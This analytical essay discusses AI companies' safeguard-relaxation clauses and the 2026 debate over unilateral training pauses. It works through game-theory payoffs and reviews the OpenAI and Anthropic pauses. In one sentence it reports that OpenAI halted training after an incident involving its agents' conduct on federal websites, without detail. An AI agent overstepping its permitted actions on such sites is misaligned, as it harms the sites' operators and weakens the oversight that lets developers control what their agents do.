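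The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

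A similar clause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in 2025 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the risk. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

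Anthropic's February 2026 version dropped the promise to pause and made its commitments depend more on what rivals do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Time reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

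#### How these clauses can hold or release restraint

A promise to match competitors can spread good practice, because when one company adopts a stronger safeguard, every company with such a promise has to follow. If companies may relax their safeguards when rivals have weaker ones, bad practice can spread too. Suppose safeguards have levels from 0 to 10, and three companies start at 8, 6 and 4. If each may fall to one level above the company below it, the middle company can go from 6 to 5, and the most careful one can then go from 8 to 6. Each is still stricter than the company below it, but both have weakened their safeguards because of the least careful company.

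OpenAI's conditions make it harder to weaken safeguards this way, if it applies them honestly. A company can rarely confirm much about the safeguards on a rival's unreleased model, and OpenAI has to admit publicly that it is lowering its own. The most important condition is probably that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and whether OpenAI can meet it depends on the kind of danger.

If a criminal can already get instructions for a weapon from one unguarded model, a second may add little risk. But a second model can add much more to the risk of accidents. If a rival's poorly controlled model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself, and a second company's model would have the same independent chance without safeguards, releasing both raises the total risk from 10% to 19%. The second company would nearly double the danger, so its rival's carelessness would not excuse releasing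 a model without safeguards.

Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it is leading, which leaves a gap when the race is close. If two companies are nearly level, each can sincerely believe that it isn't leading, so a promise like this restrains neither. A leader would also have the least time to spare in a close race. A company with a long lead would have time to delay, but it might lose that lead by doing so, and the promise would then no longer apply.

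Secrecy can also undermine these clauses. A developer that hides a safeguard gives its rivals no reason to match it, and one that hides a dangerous model may lead them to think they are ahead. A company that wants its restraint to persuade others to hold back would have to let someone verify it.

### The dispute over stopping alone

In November 2026, people who mostly agreed that a worldwide pause would be desirable argued about what a worried company should do without one. Alexander started the dispute with a post called *Against SURA*. He used SURA, which stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", to mean the view that companies, employees and countries that fear AI should stop now, with no plan for what happens if the race continues. In March he had written that almost nobody wanted a unilateral pause and that he would criticize anyone who did, but by November he thought the idea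 was becoming popular.

Alexander's main concern is that the companies most likely to stop for moral reasons are the ones that take the danger most seriously. If they drop out and the rest continue, the least careful developers will build the most powerful systems. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length a later reply in which Alexander ranks the alternatives. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about safety. If both fail, he doesn't want people to press the better side to "unilaterally surrender", which he compares to demanding that Ukraine lay down its arms because war is evil.

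Alexander's fallback, Plan C, is for careful companies to stay ahead and use their lead for safety work when it matters most. How promising this is depends on how hard the safety problem is. Alexander thinks a very well-executed version would have at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who debated him about it, thinks it is wild to expect anyone to solve the problem with a lead of six to twelve months. If Habryka is right, keeping a careful company ahead gains little, and the case for stopping becomes much stronger.

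#### What if everyone reasoned this way?

In his reply, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes Plan C in four steps. The careful companies race to widen their lead, pause together just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, make one system as safe as they can, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. He argues that in practice this is basically the same as open racing, because each side believes it is the good one and must therefore get there first.

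Buterin's test is to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way, and Plan C does badly on it. One company that speeds up may gain a lead, but if three companies that each consider themselves the most responsible speed up by the same amount, none gains a lead and all have less time. They would also have to begin their joint pause when they had the most to gain from continuing, just after spending years trying to get ahead of each other. Alexander accepts that they might fail to agree.

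Still, a rule that would be good if everyone followed it can be bad for one company to follow alone. This is the basic difficulty in the prisoner's dilemma, and Buterin's test doesn't solve it. The test is, however, a reason not to rely on a late pause that nobody has prepared for, because the companies would need an agreed definition and a way to check one another before they reached the critical point.

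Ben Pace objects to Alexander's comparisons and offers his own. In one, two militias plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and the second promises to restore democracy once it has beaten the first. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the first militia should reward the second or arrest it too. In another, a company that had worked on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

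Much of the disagreement between Pace and Alexander is about whether anyone can stop the remaining racers. In Pace's comparison, the Mexican government can arrest both militias, but in Alexander's, nobody has that kind of power over Russia and Ukraine, so if one side stops fighting, the other wins. A government that can halt every developer in its country has little reason to favor the more careful one, but that doesn't settle what a company should do while the government refuses to act.

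The essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* asks companies that reject stopping now to say under what conditions they would stop, how anyone would know those conditions had arrived, and why the public should expect them to follow through. Amodei's promise to stop if safe development proves impossible doesn't answer these questions, because he hasn't said what evidence would convince him. A company can continue development indefinitely without breaking such a promise, as long as it remains optimistic that safe development is possible.

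#### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a more limited plan, in which one leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research too. The company moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if the others don't pause. Alexander's argument about surrender hardly applies to this plan, because the company remains a competitor.

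The difference shows up in the assurance game, where each developer gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race, and a developer that restrains alone gets 0. Suppose both are racing and A considers stopping. If A stops for good, it gets 3 if B follows and 0 if B doesn't, so stopping beats racing only if the chance that B will follow is above one in three. Now suppose A stops for a few weeks and resumes if B hasn't followed, ending up with 0.8 instead of 1 in that case. Stopping then beats racing if the chance that B will follow is above about 9%.

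A time limit also gives B more reason to follow. In the prisoner's dilemma, B gets its best payoff, 4, by racing while A pauses. But if A will soon resume racing, B gets 4 only briefly before both fall back to 1. If B matches A's pause, it gets 3 for as long as both keep pausing. B therefore does better by following if it cares enough about later periods and believes that A would resume. The threat is fairly easy to believe because A would want to resume anyway if B kept racing.

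These numbers are invented, and how much a company would really lose by pausing depends on how close its rivals are. Gan's leading country could pause for up to a year before its rival overtook it, but the leading companies are much closer together, so one that paused for a few weeks might lose a product launch or the lead. But a company that pauses alone takes less antitrust risk than one that signs a joint pause.

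#### Are conditional promises easier to make?

Irving disputes that a promise to pause only if others pause is easier to get from a company than an actual pause, even though it demands less. To keep such a promise, a company has to decide whether its rivals have really stopped, or would stop if it did. The evidence will be ambiguous and depend on guesses about how the rivals reason, and companies don't usually act on such evidence. A company that pauses alone can start without settling these questions. It can also define the pause around its own teams and projects, which is much simpler than finding a definition that fits every company. Irving proposes that it work with others afterwards to adapt and strengthen the definition.

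He is right that the two requests are difficult in different ways. Executives can halt a training run in a day, but judging whether Google has stopped its capability research might take months and still leave them unsure. However, the same uncertainty returns at the end of Irving's pause, when the company has to decide whether the others followed. A rival may announce a pause and continue with smaller experiments, or slow down without saying so.

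While it is unclear whether rivals have stopped training, a company that made a conditional promise keeps training, whereas a company in a limited pause stays stopped until the deadline. Irving's plan therefore gains some time even if nobody ever settles the question, while a conditional promise may gain none. However, the pausing company is certain to lose training time without knowing how its rivals will respond, which the conditional promise was meant to avoid.

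A company could combine a temporary pause with a conditional promise to extend it. It could pause for six weeks, name the developers it wants to follow, and publish what evidence it would accept that they had, such as an evaluator's statement that no large training run was under way. If enough of them followed by the deadline, the pause would continue under common rules. The deadline would limit the company's losses if they didn't, and specifying the evidence in advance would leave less room for argument about whether to resume.

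### Two pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back training alone since September 2026, which allows a partial test of these arguments.

OpenAI halted training of its latest models in September after an incident involving its agents' conduct on federal websites. The halt didn't by itself affect models already on sale, so customers could keep using them.

No rival is known to have stopped training in response. Altman and Brockman complained of a competitive disadvantage, which would make little sense if OpenAI's main competitors had stopped too. METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up also suggests that rivals kept training, because METR was working inside the company throughout September.

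On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and safety before training the next generation, and it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

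Anthropic used the time much as Irving recommends. It had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that these would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

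Six weeks is a short delay, but it may matter more than it would have a year earlier. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, a six-week pause now loses as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have before. The actual loss is smaller, because only the pretraining run has stopped. The delay also came at an awkward time because Anthropic had new shareholders. It had listed its shares on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, in what UA.News calls the largest public offering in history.

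OpenAI's proposal for capability thresholds, published a few hours after Amodei's essay, did not include a matching delay. No other developer is known to have announced one by December 5, but five days is too short to conclude that none will. A rival would also have to decide what would count as matching the delay, since it may not have had a large run planned for those weeks.

#### Why the pauses are a weak test

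Neither pause was the kind Irving defends. As far as is publicly known, neither company named rivals it wanted to join the pause, set them a deadline, or made the length of its own pause depend on their response. Anthropic's restart depends on its safety work, and OpenAI was responding to its own agents' behavior. A competitor could reasonably see OpenAI's September halt as a repair to its own systems and feel no obligation to stop as well.

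The two cases therefore can't show that an explicit invitation would fail, but they are evidence against the hope that a pause will spread by example alone. They are also evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping alone impossible. The employees' petition in July had blamed "intense competitive pressure" for each company's inability to slow down alone, Axios reported. Within five months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed down alone, though only briefly and without stopping all their work.

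Developers have followed each other's examples more readily when they had to give up less to do so. For instance, OpenAI soon matched Anthropic's offer to admit embedded evaluators, though with narrower access. Amodei writes that recruiting can help a practice spread. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, but it is plausible for embedded evaluators or published risk reports, which a rival can copy without falling behind. A rival that copies a training pause loses progress immediately, and a few recruits are unlikely to make up for that.
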